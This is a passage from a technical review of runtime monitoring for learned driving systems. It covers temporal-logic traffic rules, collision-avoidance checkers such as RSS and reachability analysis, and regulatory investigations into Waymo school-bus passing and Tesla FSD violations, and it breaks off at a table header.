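# Runtime monitoring of learned driving systems beyond collision avoidance

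## What a runtime monitor checks in a learned driving system

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system as it runs and reports whether its behaviour satisfies a formally written requirement. In automated driving, the monitored system is the software of a car, called the *ego vehicle*, and the requirement can be anything from "never touch another object" to the right-of-way rules at a junction. Much of that software now consists of *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers want a separate check because nobody can tell by inspecting such a component what it will do at the next crossing. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) found in *REDriver* that existing monitors handled only simple requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and responded with blunt measures such as emergency braking. Traffic law covers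 much more than collisions, and how much of it a monitor can check depends partly on what information the driving system's design makes available to it.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, are *modular*. A perception module turns camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data into a description of the surroundings. A planning module takes that description and a prediction of how other road users will move, and computes a *planned trajectory*, which lists the vehicle's future positions and speeds with their times. A control module converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

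The modules exchange messages that another program can read. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the ego vehicle is travelling at 7.01 metres per second, and the planned trajectory puts it 44.75 metres further on after eight seconds, at 3.89 metres per second. The accompanying prediction is that the traffic light ahead will change from green through yellow to red. A monitor between planning and control can read both messages and replace the trajectory before the control module receives it, without internal changes to either module. Whether the fog lights are on depends on commands that do not exist yet at that point, so REDriver leaves a placeholder for them and runs a further check after the control module.

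An *end-to-end model* uses one neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or driving commands. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, place it at the extreme of a range of designs. In some intermediate designs, a network only estimates a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a conventional planner does the rest. In others, a network receives ready-made boxes around the objects and does the prediction and planning itself.

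A pure end-to-end model has no internal message that gives the colour of the traffic light, so a monitor can access only the sensor data going in and the commands coming out. *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues) presents M4PC, a monitor that works from these alone. It runs its own perception on the camera images to produce a scene graph (a graph of road users, lanes and signs and the relations between them), then compares the commands with what the rules require in that scene. The monitor therefore depends on a second perception system, which is itself a neural network and makes its own mistakes.

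A monitor can also check activity inside a network. One method that Cheng and colleagues describe records which neurons switched on and off for the training data and rejects a decision when a new input produces a pattern outside that record. This detects unfamiliar input but not necessarily rule-breaking, since a car can run a red light in familiar surroundings. The method also requires access to the training data and the network's internals. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that companies often buy learned components from suppliers and see neither the training data nor the weights.

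### Why testing and proof leave a gap

Testing before deployment covers only the situations that testers thought of or happened to encounter. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) cites an estimate that road tests would have to cover 11 billion miles to demonstrate human-level safety on fatalities. All the autonomous vehicles registered in California drove a total of 9 million miles in 2023. At that rate, the tests would take more than a thousand years. Fleets are growing, so this comparison will become outdated. But the estimate covers only fatalities, not the many rules that a car can break without killing anyone.

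Formal verification seeks a stronger guarantee than runtime monitoring, a proof that every possible execution of a system satisfies the requirement. Such a proof needs a model of the car and the traffic around it. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) found that most verification work dealt with following another vehicle and with keeping or changing lanes, because a suitable model of the surroundings is hard to find and the full set of traffic rules is hard to formalise. Most methods that handle arbitrary traffic do the verification during the drive, by computing every position that the vehicles could reach from the present situation.

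Neural networks make driving systems even harder to verify. Writing about aircraft, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues note in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that perception networks challenge current verification methods and that engineers treat them as black boxes. Proofs about parts of a driving system are still useful. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines verification of a model of one Autoware module with a monitor for the running code, but the whole driving task is much larger than a controller.

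Runtime monitoring examines only the current execution. It works even when no model of the system is available (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*), but a clean result for one trip does not guarantee a clean result for the next.

### From a red light to a verdict

Article 38(3) of China's road traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, with an exception for right turns that hinder nobody. For a car that is not turning right, Sun and colleagues translate the rule roughly as follows:

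> Whenever the light is red, the stop line or the junction is less than 2 metres ahead, and the car is not turning right, the car's speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within 3 seconds.

To check this, a monitor needs a series of *scenes*, snapshots of the ego vehicle and its surroundings at one instant. In each scene it evaluates the *atomic propositions*, the basic statements from which the formula is built: "the light is red", "the stop line is less than 2 metres ahead", "the speed is below 0.5". Each is either true or false in a given scene. The scenes in order of time form a *trace*, and the monitor's answer about the trace is its *verdict*. The planned trajectory described above gives this trace for a car going straight on:

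| Second | Light | Distance to stop line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Red, and line less than 2 m ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | 44 | 7.01 | false |
| 2 | yellow | 30.66 | 6.13 | false |
| 4 | yellow | 19.17 | 5.44 | false |
| 6 | yellow | 8.15 | 5.09 | false |
| 8 | red | −0.75 | 3.89 | true |

Up to second 6 the condition is false and the formula requires nothing. At second 8 the light is red and the car is 0.75 metres past the line (a negative distance, which counts as less than 2), still rolling at 3.89 metres per second. This starts an obligation that runs until second 11. Because the trace stops at second 8, it neither satisfies nor violates the formula, however bad the plan looks to a human reader. For such cases Bollig gives monitors a third verdict, a question mark, beside true and false. If the car rolls on at walking pace past second 11, the verdict becomes permanently false.

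A monitor needs a third verdict, besides true and false, when a requirement extends over time. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) describes a monitor that checks spatial requirements on a traffic scene. This monitor needs only true and false, because a single snapshot contains all the information relevant to those requirements.

Software can translate the formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and takes one step per scene, so the monitor doesn't need to store the whole trip. For the red-light rule, the states amount to "no obligation", "obligation open for so many time steps" and "violated". *ProbGuard* (2025) uses an auxiliary automaton like this for time-bounded traffic rules, such as one requiring a car to move off within a fixed time after the light turns green.

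### The temporal operators

"Always" and "within 3 seconds" are *temporal operators*. They come from temporal logic, which extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with statements about order in time.

- **Always**, written G, requires something of every scene. A speed limit is the plainest case: G(speed < limit).
- **Next**, written X, refers to the following scene. "Too close to a vehicle now, and too close in the next scene", or tooClose ∧ X tooClose, is a crude first definition of tailgating.
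- **Until**, written U, requires one thing to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. Mehdipour and colleagues give the example of a car that must slow down until the pedestrian on the road has reached the pavement.
- **Within an interval** puts a time limit on an operator. Slowing down and coming to a complete stop within 5 seconds becomes slowDown U<sub>[0,5]</sub> stop. The red-light formula puts the limit on *eventually*, written F, which requires only that something becomes true at some point.

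Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses temporal operators without time limits, so only the order of events matters. Its variant LTLf applies to finite traces, such as the record of one overtaking manoeuvre. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators and works directly on numerical signals such as speed and distance. It can also return a number, called robustness, that measures how far a trace is from breaking a rule.

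### Which requirements a finite trace can refute

A monitor has observed only a finite part of the drive at any moment, and some requirements cannot be refuted from a finite part. A requirement is called a *safety property* if every violation shows in a finite stretch of behaviour and no later behaviour can undo it. In Bollig's definition, every infinite trace *w* that violates the requirement has a finite beginning *u* such that *u* followed by any continuation *v* is also a violation.

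The formal term "safety property" has little to do with the everyday word "safe". Mehdipour and colleagues remark that "Stay in the lane at all times" is a safety property, although leaving the lane is acceptable before a left turn. "The car eventually makes room for the ambulance" is not a safety property in the formal sense, even though it concerns human lives.

During a trip, a monitor can never return "false" for the requirement that the car eventually stops, because any finite trace without a stop can be extended by a scene in which the car stands still, and the extended trace satisfies the requirement. The monitor can return "true" as soon as the car stops. LTLf does assign "false" to a completed trip without a stop, but by then the trip is over. If the requirement is instead that the car stops within 3 seconds, the monitor can return "false" once 3 seconds have passed without a stop,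 because no continuation can satisfy the requirement. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes the general point that a response that must come at some time is the classic example of a requirement outside the safety class, while a response that must come within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) stress in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that a finite observation can generally establish that a safety property has been violated, but not that it is satisfied. A car that has respected every red light for an hour may run the next one. The useful output of a traffic-law monitor is therefore its alarm, and the absence of an alarm means only that no violation has shown up so far.

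Some requirements mix both kinds. Take "Whenever a pedestrian is on the road, slow down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement". A monitor can detect a violation immediately if the car stops slowing down too early. The requirement is also violated if the pedestrian never reaches the pavement, but a monitor can never detect that. Researchers disagree about which requirements count as monitorable. Aceto and colleagues discuss the requirement that failure never occurs and success eventually comes, which in driving might be "never collide, and eventually arrive". One established definition counts it as monitorable because a verdict always remains possible, while others exclude it because some violations would go unnoticed. No finite trace can confirm or refute a requirement such as "the car returns to the right-hand lane again and again", and Bollig classes this pattern as not monitorable.

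Time limits remove most of these difficulties. "Never spend more than 60 seconds outside the right-hand lane" is an ordinary safety property, and so is "never collide, and arrive within the hour". Traffic law rarely needs an unlimited "eventually", because a driver who has to yield or clear a junction must do so now or soon. Once someone replaces "soon" with a number, a monitor can in principle detect the violation. Ouaknine and Worrell study a timed logic for exactly this class of properties in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, covering requirements that must always hold and responses that must come in time. The STL-based language in REDriver has proved expressive enough for the traffic laws of China and Singapore.

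So the logic of finite traces did not confine monitors to checking for collisions. However, the standard results assume that the monitor receives the true value of every proposition. Bollig shows that without this assumption, no monitor can distinguish a faulty run from a faultless one if both produce the same observations. This happens when a lorry hides a red light from a driving monitor. The 2 metres and the 3 seconds must also come from another source, because the article on red lights contains neither.

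### Detecting, predicting and enforcing

A *detecting* monitor reports a violation once it has happened. The report is still useful, because a car that has just crossed into the opposing lane can steer back, and a fleet operator can collect the reports as evidence about the system. *Scene Flow Specifications* suggests tightening the requirement so that the alarm comes when the car is within 25 centimetres of the opposing lane.

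A predictive monitor raises the alarm before a violation, so it needs some estimate of what will happen next. In a modular system, the planned trajectory provides one. *ProbGuard* instead uses a probabilistic model of the environment to compute the probability that no violation will occur. Sharifi and colleagues train a network to forecast how close the vehicle will come to a limit, and they use the pessimistic end of the forecast because a missed violation is worse than a needless warning. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated data to learn short STL formulas that predict violations from what the sensors can observe. A predicted violation may never happen, since a pedestrian may step back or the planner may change the plan a moment later.

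A monitor that performs *runtime enforcement* also changes the system's output so that the requirement holds. The change may be a *fallback*, a simple action or controller that takes over after an alarm, such as an emergency stop, or it may be a much smaller adjustment. In the version of the red-light rule that Toledo and colleagues use, the acceleration command must lie between −1.00 and −0.25 when the light for the ego vehicle's lane is red or yellow. If the driving system outputs +1.00, M4PC replaces it with the nearest permitted value, −0.25. It leaves permitted commands unchanged. Mistaken alarms are more serious under enforcement, because a monitor that detects a nonexistent red light will slow the car down in moving traffic, whereas one that only keeps a log would waste some of an engineer's time.

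## Collision-avoidance monitors and why they came first

Between 2014 and 2020, three groups of researchers published checkers that should stop a driving system from causing a collision, whatever software does the driving. One brakes for anything in the vehicle's path, another uses a formula to set and enforce a minimum distance, and the third computes every position that other road users could reach. All three follow an older pattern from control engineering, the *Simplex architecture*.

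### The Simplex pattern

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) credits Simplex to the computer scientist Lui Sha. A Simplex system has two controllers, each able to do the whole job. The high-performance controller does it well but is usually too complex to verify. The high-assurance controller may do it crudely, but engineers can show that it works. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the high-assurance controller when the system approaches an unsafe state.

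In a learned driving system, a neural network replaces the high-performance controller, and the fallback can be as simple as applying the brakes fully. The safety argument then rests on the decision module and the fallback, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the argument. The difficulty is switching early enough for the brakes to stop the car before it reaches the obstacle, but not so early that the car keeps stopping unnecessarily. The three designs differ mainly in how they calculate the last moment at which the fallback still succeeds.

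### Braking for anything in the path

The simplest of the three designs is also the most recent. *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (Zhang, Grieser and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network trained at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany to drive a model vehicle. The network converted lidar point clouds directly into drive torques and steering angles. It learned from recordings of people driving the vehicle by remote control, not from explicit rules, so nobody could guarantee that it had learned the necessary rules. Sun and colleagues describe the monitor that ran alongside the network, which measured the distance to obstacles on the current trajectory and applied the emergency brake when a collision was likely.

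Aniculaesei and colleagues, from the same institute, describe a later version. The monitor uses the current speed and steering angle to compute the area the vehicle would sweep over while braking. On the model car, this *safe zone* is a rectangle when the car drives straight and a segment of a circle when it turns, and it grows with speed. If lidar points fall inside the zone, the monitor triggers an emergency stop. Only a human safety driver, in the vehicle or at a remote control centre, can then release the brake. The monitor's only other check is that the camera images are sharp enough to be valid, and it also triggers an emergency stop if they are not.

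The researchers tested this version on a model car and then on a full-size electric delivery vehicle, which they drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. Once they had adjusted the zone, the vehicle always stopped at least 1 metre short. Outdoors, the lidar also returned "ghost points" where there was no object. After the researchers added a height cut-off and a filter that grouped the points into objects, the vehicle drove several laps without an unnecessary stop. The tests were limited to low speeds and did not include moving obstacles. A car braking at 4 m/s² stops within 4 metres from 20 km/h but needs 50 metres from 72 km/h, and the lidar has to be reliable over that whole distance.

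### A formula for the safe distance

The Clausthal zone depends only on the ego vehicle's motion. This is too crude in fast traffic, because a car ahead moving at 15 metres per second will travel some distance even if it brakes as hard as it can. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also takes the other car's motion into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology.

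Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car never cause an accident and that it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car is never in an accident, because a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

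For two cars in the same lane, the worst reasonable case goes as follows. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone may expect. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the meantime it may even be accelerating. It then brakes, perhaps only moderately, until it stops. The minimum safe distance is the gap that just prevents contact:

> d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / (2b<sub>min</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>² / (2b<sub>max</sub>)

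Here v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b<sub>min</sub> is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply, and b<sub>max</sub> is the strongest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose the rear car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car at 15 m/s. The response time is 1 second, the acceleration 2 m/s², the weakest braking 4 m/s² and the strongest braking 8 m/s².

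| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, response time at constant speed | 20 × 1 | 20.0 |
| Rear car, extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 1² | 1.0 |
| Rear car, braking from 22 m/s | 22² / (2 × 4) | 60.5 |
| Front car, braking from 15 m/s | 15² / (2 × 8) | −14.1 |
| **Minimum safe distance** | | **67.4** |

If the gap shrinks below 67.4 metres, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must give a *proper response*. For 1 second it may do anything except accelerate at more than 2 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the situation is no longer dangerous.

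Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car in front. A drive starts in a safe situation. Whenever the distance falls to the minimum, the proper response still prevents a crash, because the formula defines the minimum that way. Each dangerous episode therefore ends in a safe situation, and the argument repeats from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the lengthwise part of RSS prevents collisions, and derived monitors from the same formal model.

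The proof holds only if the front car does not brake harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse. Assuming a larger value for the front car's braking covers more cases but makes the car behind drive more cautiously. With an infinite value, the last term vanishes and the formula assumes that every car ahead could stop instantly, which gives 81.5 metres in the example. With a response time of half a second and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the distance falls to 33 metres. These values cannot be determined by mathematics alone, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set them.

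RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too small. RSS calculates a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each other road user separately, and by obeying the strictest limit, the ego vehicle obeys them all. This works because the definitions prevent the limits from contradicting each other. For example, RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, since that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

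### Every position another car could reach

RSS needs separate definitions for cars in the same lane, oncoming traffic, crossing routes and car parks, whereas online verification with *reachable sets* uses one procedure for all of them. For each other road user, a program computes the set of positions it could occupy at each future time, given limits on how it can move. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, count a manoeuvre as safe if the area the automated vehicle occupies never intersects the area others might occupy. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

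The front car from the RSS example shows how such sets grow. If it can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will be 11 to 16 metres further on after one second, 14 to 34 metres after two, and 14 to 76 metres after four. A planner that had to avoid all these positions for the rest of the journey would soon have no path left.

The solution is to verify a short piece of the intended trajectory together with an escape route. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that always keeps a *fail-safe trajectory*, an already verified manoeuvre to a safe state. At each step, the planner looks for a new trajectory that will leave a fail-safe manoeuvre available at the next step. If verification fails, it adapts the trajectory and tries again. In the worst case, the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous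 step. The safety guarantee follows by induction, as in RSS.

The fail-safe manoeuvre need not be an emergency stop. Gentler braking is more comfortable but takes longer. At 20 m/s, stopping takes 5 seconds at 4 m/s², twice as long as at 8 m/s². The program must therefore look further ahead, where the reachable sets are larger and rule out more trajectories. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

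Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, turned the method into a layer for existing motion planners that verifies each planned trajectory during the drive. In 2020, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* called the goal *legal safety*, meaning that the automated vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The calculation assumes that other road users follow traffic law, which shrinks the sets of positions they can reach, but the property it verifies is still the absence of collisions.

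In Simplex terms, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Complex controller | What the checker tests | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clausthal monitor (2020) | End-to-end network | Is there an obstacle in the braking zone? | Emergency stop |
| RSS (2017) | Any planner | Is the distance to a road user below the minimum? | Braking, lengthwise or sideways, at a fixed minimum rate |
| Online verification (2014–2020) | Any planner | Could the vehicle's path overlap with positions that others can reach? | Last verified fail-safe trajectory |

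Online verification departs furthest from the original pattern, because its fallback is a new trajectory at every step and not a fixed second controller.

### Why collision avoidance was tractable

Collisions injure people, which is reason enough to monitor for them first. Collision avoidance is also unusually easy to check. A comparison with the red-light rule, which requires a car at the stop line to slow almost to a halt within 3 seconds, shows why.

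The Clausthal monitor only has to make a geometric check of whether a certain area contains something solid. It doesn't need to classify the object, because a bin, a child and a parked van all reflect laser light, and the vehicle should stop for any of them. For the red-light rule, the monitor would have to detect the traffic light, identify its colour, and determine whether it applies to the ego vehicle's lane.

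A zone check also needs no memory, and RSS needs only a little. For each pair of cars, RSS stores when the situation became dangerous and whether the lengthwise or the sideways distance became unsafe last, because its proper response depends on both. A car that was driving safely alongside another must stop drifting towards it, whereas a car that was following must brake.

On a single lane, the car behind is always responsible for the gap, but at a junction responsibility also depends on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a main road that meets a side road with a stop sign. Judged by distance and speed alone, any car approaching on the side road appears about to drive into the main-road traffic, which would have to slow down each time. RSS therefore needs information about which route has priority, and like any monitor for traffic law, it depends on a map or on perception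 for this.

A monitor can measure distance without the neural network that drives the car. It can apply a few lines of geometry to raw lidar points, and this code shares no training data or weights with the network, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons. However, the network in the 2020 experiment also took its input from a lidar, and if a monitor reads the same sensor, dirt on the lens can make both fail.

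People also agree more on what a collision is than on what counts as stopping "at" a red light, which someone has to define in metres and seconds. The braking values in RSS also have to be chosen, but the event they serve to prevent is not in dispute.

Finally, when a collision monitor raises an alarm, the obvious response is to brake. Braking usually prevents the collision and lowers the speed of any impact that still happens. It can still be wrong, for instance on a railway crossing or with a lorry close behind. For many traffic rules, however, braking does not correct a violation. Sun and colleagues found that Apollo sometimes broke Chinese law by stopping before a junction at a green light when it had room to pass, and emergency braking can only prolong that violation.

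### A red light at an empty junction

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h and drives straight through a red light. The view into the side roads is clear, and no other vehicle or pedestrian is nearby.

The Clausthal monitor detects no lidar points in its zone and raises no alarm. Online verification computes the positions that other road users could reach, but no other road users are present, so the trajectory passes. RSS has a provision for traffic lights but produces the same result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues translate the lights into priority, so that a route with a green light has priority over a route with a red one. Priority is a relation between two road users, so when only one is present, there is no distance to compute and no dangerous situation.

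"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" explicitly rejects the rule that whoever had the red light is to blame. In its example, a car is stuck in the middle of a junction while its own light is red, and another car approaches on green from far enough away to stop. The approaching car must brake, because "right of way is given, not taken". A monitor that checked only the red-light rule would not flag the approaching car if it drove on. Collision-avoidance and traffic-rule monitors each catch something the other misses, so a car needs both.

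A monitor that checks only distances to other road users also misses illegal conduct that has not yet endangered a particular person. It would not detect a car driving in fog without fog lights, because the lights do not affect those distances, or a car speeding on an empty road, because there is no other road user to measure a distance to.

### Were earlier monitors really limited to simple properties?

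Sun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing monitors were limited to simple requirements and blunt responses. This claim is too strong as a statement about *monitoring*, although the three designs above seem to support it.

Five years earlier, the survey by Cheng and colleagues had already described runtime monitors with specifications in signal temporal logic and related languages. Sun and colleagues cite work by Watanabe and colleagues that, according to *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025), automatically generated monitors from requirements in signal temporal logic and applied them to two functions, one that prevents false starts and one that mitigates pile-ups. Researchers had also written traffic rules as formulas and checked recorded trajectories against them. REDriver took its specification language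 and checking algorithm from LawBreaker, an earlier testing tool. LawBreaker already evaluated more than collisions, since it had generated simulated scenarios in which Apollo breaks Chinese traffic law.

The claim is much more accurate for *enforcement*. The earlier enforcers for cars that Sun and colleagues list include one that restarts misbehaving parts of the driving software, one that stops the car when it breaks a policy, and the Clausthal monitor, which brakes. Cheng and colleagues also describe "failure prevention monitors" that force a system to behave correctly, and Desai and colleagues had made the planned trajectories of mobile robots follow formulas in signal temporal logic. None of these enforced a national traffic code on a car's driving system. In the body of their paper, Sun and colleagues claim only that no existing approach supported runtime enforcement of such properties,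 and this narrower claim holds up well.

The word "blunt" is fair to the Clausthal monitor but less so to online verification, which by 2018 could replace a rejected plan with an adapted trajectory or a moderate braking manoeuvre. REDriver added a way to adjust the plan to follow traffic rules in general.

### The case for keeping the monitor simple

Monitors were kept simple partly to make certification practical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than the human rate they assume. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would restart with every change to the planning software. Learned components change often, but a checker that stays the same avoids this problem if it is small enough for people to verify once. They therefore intended their RSS model to be "efficiently verifiable"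 from the beginning. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to preventive braking for human drivers, calls the original a "safety seal" on a self-driving car's decisions.

A richer monitor is also less independent of the driving system, because its own perception network, like the one in M4PC, may make the same mistakes. Aniculaesei and Elhajji encountered a version of this problem when they tested a traffic-light monitor in simulation. The monitor detected every relevant light within 76 metres and reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. At less than 25 metres from the junction, however, it had trouble telling the relevant light from neighbouring ones, a distinction that a monitor measuring distance to solid objects does not need to make.

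False alarms are the remaining concern. *Safe Perception* (2022) points out that a perception monitor which rarely misses an object usually reports many objects that do not exist, and each of these can cause unwanted braking. More rules create more opportunities for error, but simple monitors also raise false alarms. In a delivery scenario that Aniculaesei and colleagues designed, the road narrows until the van's safe zone touches the edges. The van makes an emergency stop although it could get through, because the monitor is too simple to distinguish a tight gap from a blocked road. A remote driver then has to switch the van to a slower mode with a smaller zone.

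One way to keep the monitor small is to have the main controller do the harder work. In Certified Control, a variant of Simplex developed by Jackson and colleagues and described by Aniculaesei and colleagues, the main controller must submit a certificate with evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only has to check the evidence, which is often easier than finding it. Jackson and colleagues worked this out for lidar data, with a proof by hand. It is less clear whether a planner could produce equally compact evidence that it has yielded to the right vehicle, since that evidence would itself depend on interpreting the scene.

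Layering monitors is more practical. The arguments for simplicity are convincing for the last line of defence, where a missed obstacle may kill someone and the monitor can stop the car, but they are much weaker as reasons to have no other monitor. Apollo already gives its stop command precedence over the planned trajectory, so a traffic-law monitor that adjusts the trajectory can't cancel an emergency stop. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) also separates two checks. One verifier tests whether a plan is physically feasible and obeys traffic rules, and the other tests whether the accompanying fail-safe trajectory avoids every position that other road users could reach in the worst case.

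### The designs in 2025 and 2026

That 2024 design uses worst-case occupancies and fail-safe trajectories as one part of a larger decision system. Work on collision avoidance is also unfinished, even for basic emergency braking. *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that current systems mainly handle targets in the direction of travel and may perform less well when something cuts in from the side or the vehicle is turning.

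The Clausthal institute has extended its monitoring to traffic law and perception. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's traffic-light monitor uses requirements in linear temporal logic for whether a car should stop or continue when the light turns amber. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes two monitors for perception. Several different neural networks detect objects in parallel, and the first monitor excludes any network whose results deviate too far from the others. The second looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a perception method without machine learning, which groups lidar points and fits rectangles to them for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

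The fallback has changed more than the monitored property. In 2020 an alarm led to braking, whereas the 2026 design lets the car continue on simpler perception and keeps the emergency stop for cases where that is not enough. Both monitors were tested on a vehicle. If the networks all learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. The simpler perception also supplies shapes and positions but no traffic-light colours, so a car that depends on it can still avoid obstacles but cannot tell when a light is red.

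## Rule-breaking without a crash, and what regulators require

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeats that figure while describing two recalls, each covering the company's whole fleet. One recall concerns cars that did not obey lane closures, and the other concerns cars that did not obey a police officer's hand signals. A fleet can have a good crash record and still break traffic rules often enough for regulators to act. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 are public because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, publishes its investigation files and the recall reports that companies must send it.

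### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and remain stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known event caused by the software fault it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

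The fault came from a conflict between two sensible behaviours, yielding to school buses and staying out of their way. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car already yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road.

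Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin incident, the car stopped briefly, then set off while a student was crossing the street.

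Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving in Austin at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo declined to suspend service because it considered its software fix sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It had installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

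A distance monitor would probably not have intervened. Waymo reported no collisions, and its collision-avoidance sensing was working normally while the cars drove past the buses. At 5 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 0.6 metres, so a braking zone like the one in the Clausthal monitor would extend little beyond the front bumper. The monitor might well stop the car for a child who stepped into that zone, but the car would already have broken the law, because the duty to remain stopped applies earlier, when a child may still be out of sight behind the bus.

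A monitor for the bus rule could have helped in the autumn of 2025. The cars recognised the buses and yielded to them, but then wrongly decided to move. A monitor that read the perception messages and the planned trajectory could have rejected any plan to move while the signals were on.

An incident on 12 January 2026 would have been harder to catch. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A driverless Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A monitor that relied on that answer to determine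 whether the signals were on would have approved the manoeuvre. Only a second, independent reading of the lights could have contradicted the assistant's answer.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. These comparisons help in judging how much risk the fault added, but the Texas rule applies even when other drivers break it.

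The case is still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix, so the violations did not stop. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total count is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Without that total, "most" is weak evidence about the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since, so the weekly rate could have fallen even though most incidents came later.

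### Red lights and opposing lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible for obeying the law. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD that covers about 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, among them 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. NHTSA sorted the reports by the rule that the car allegedly broke:

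| Alleged violation | Drivers' complaints | Mandatory crash reports | Media reports |
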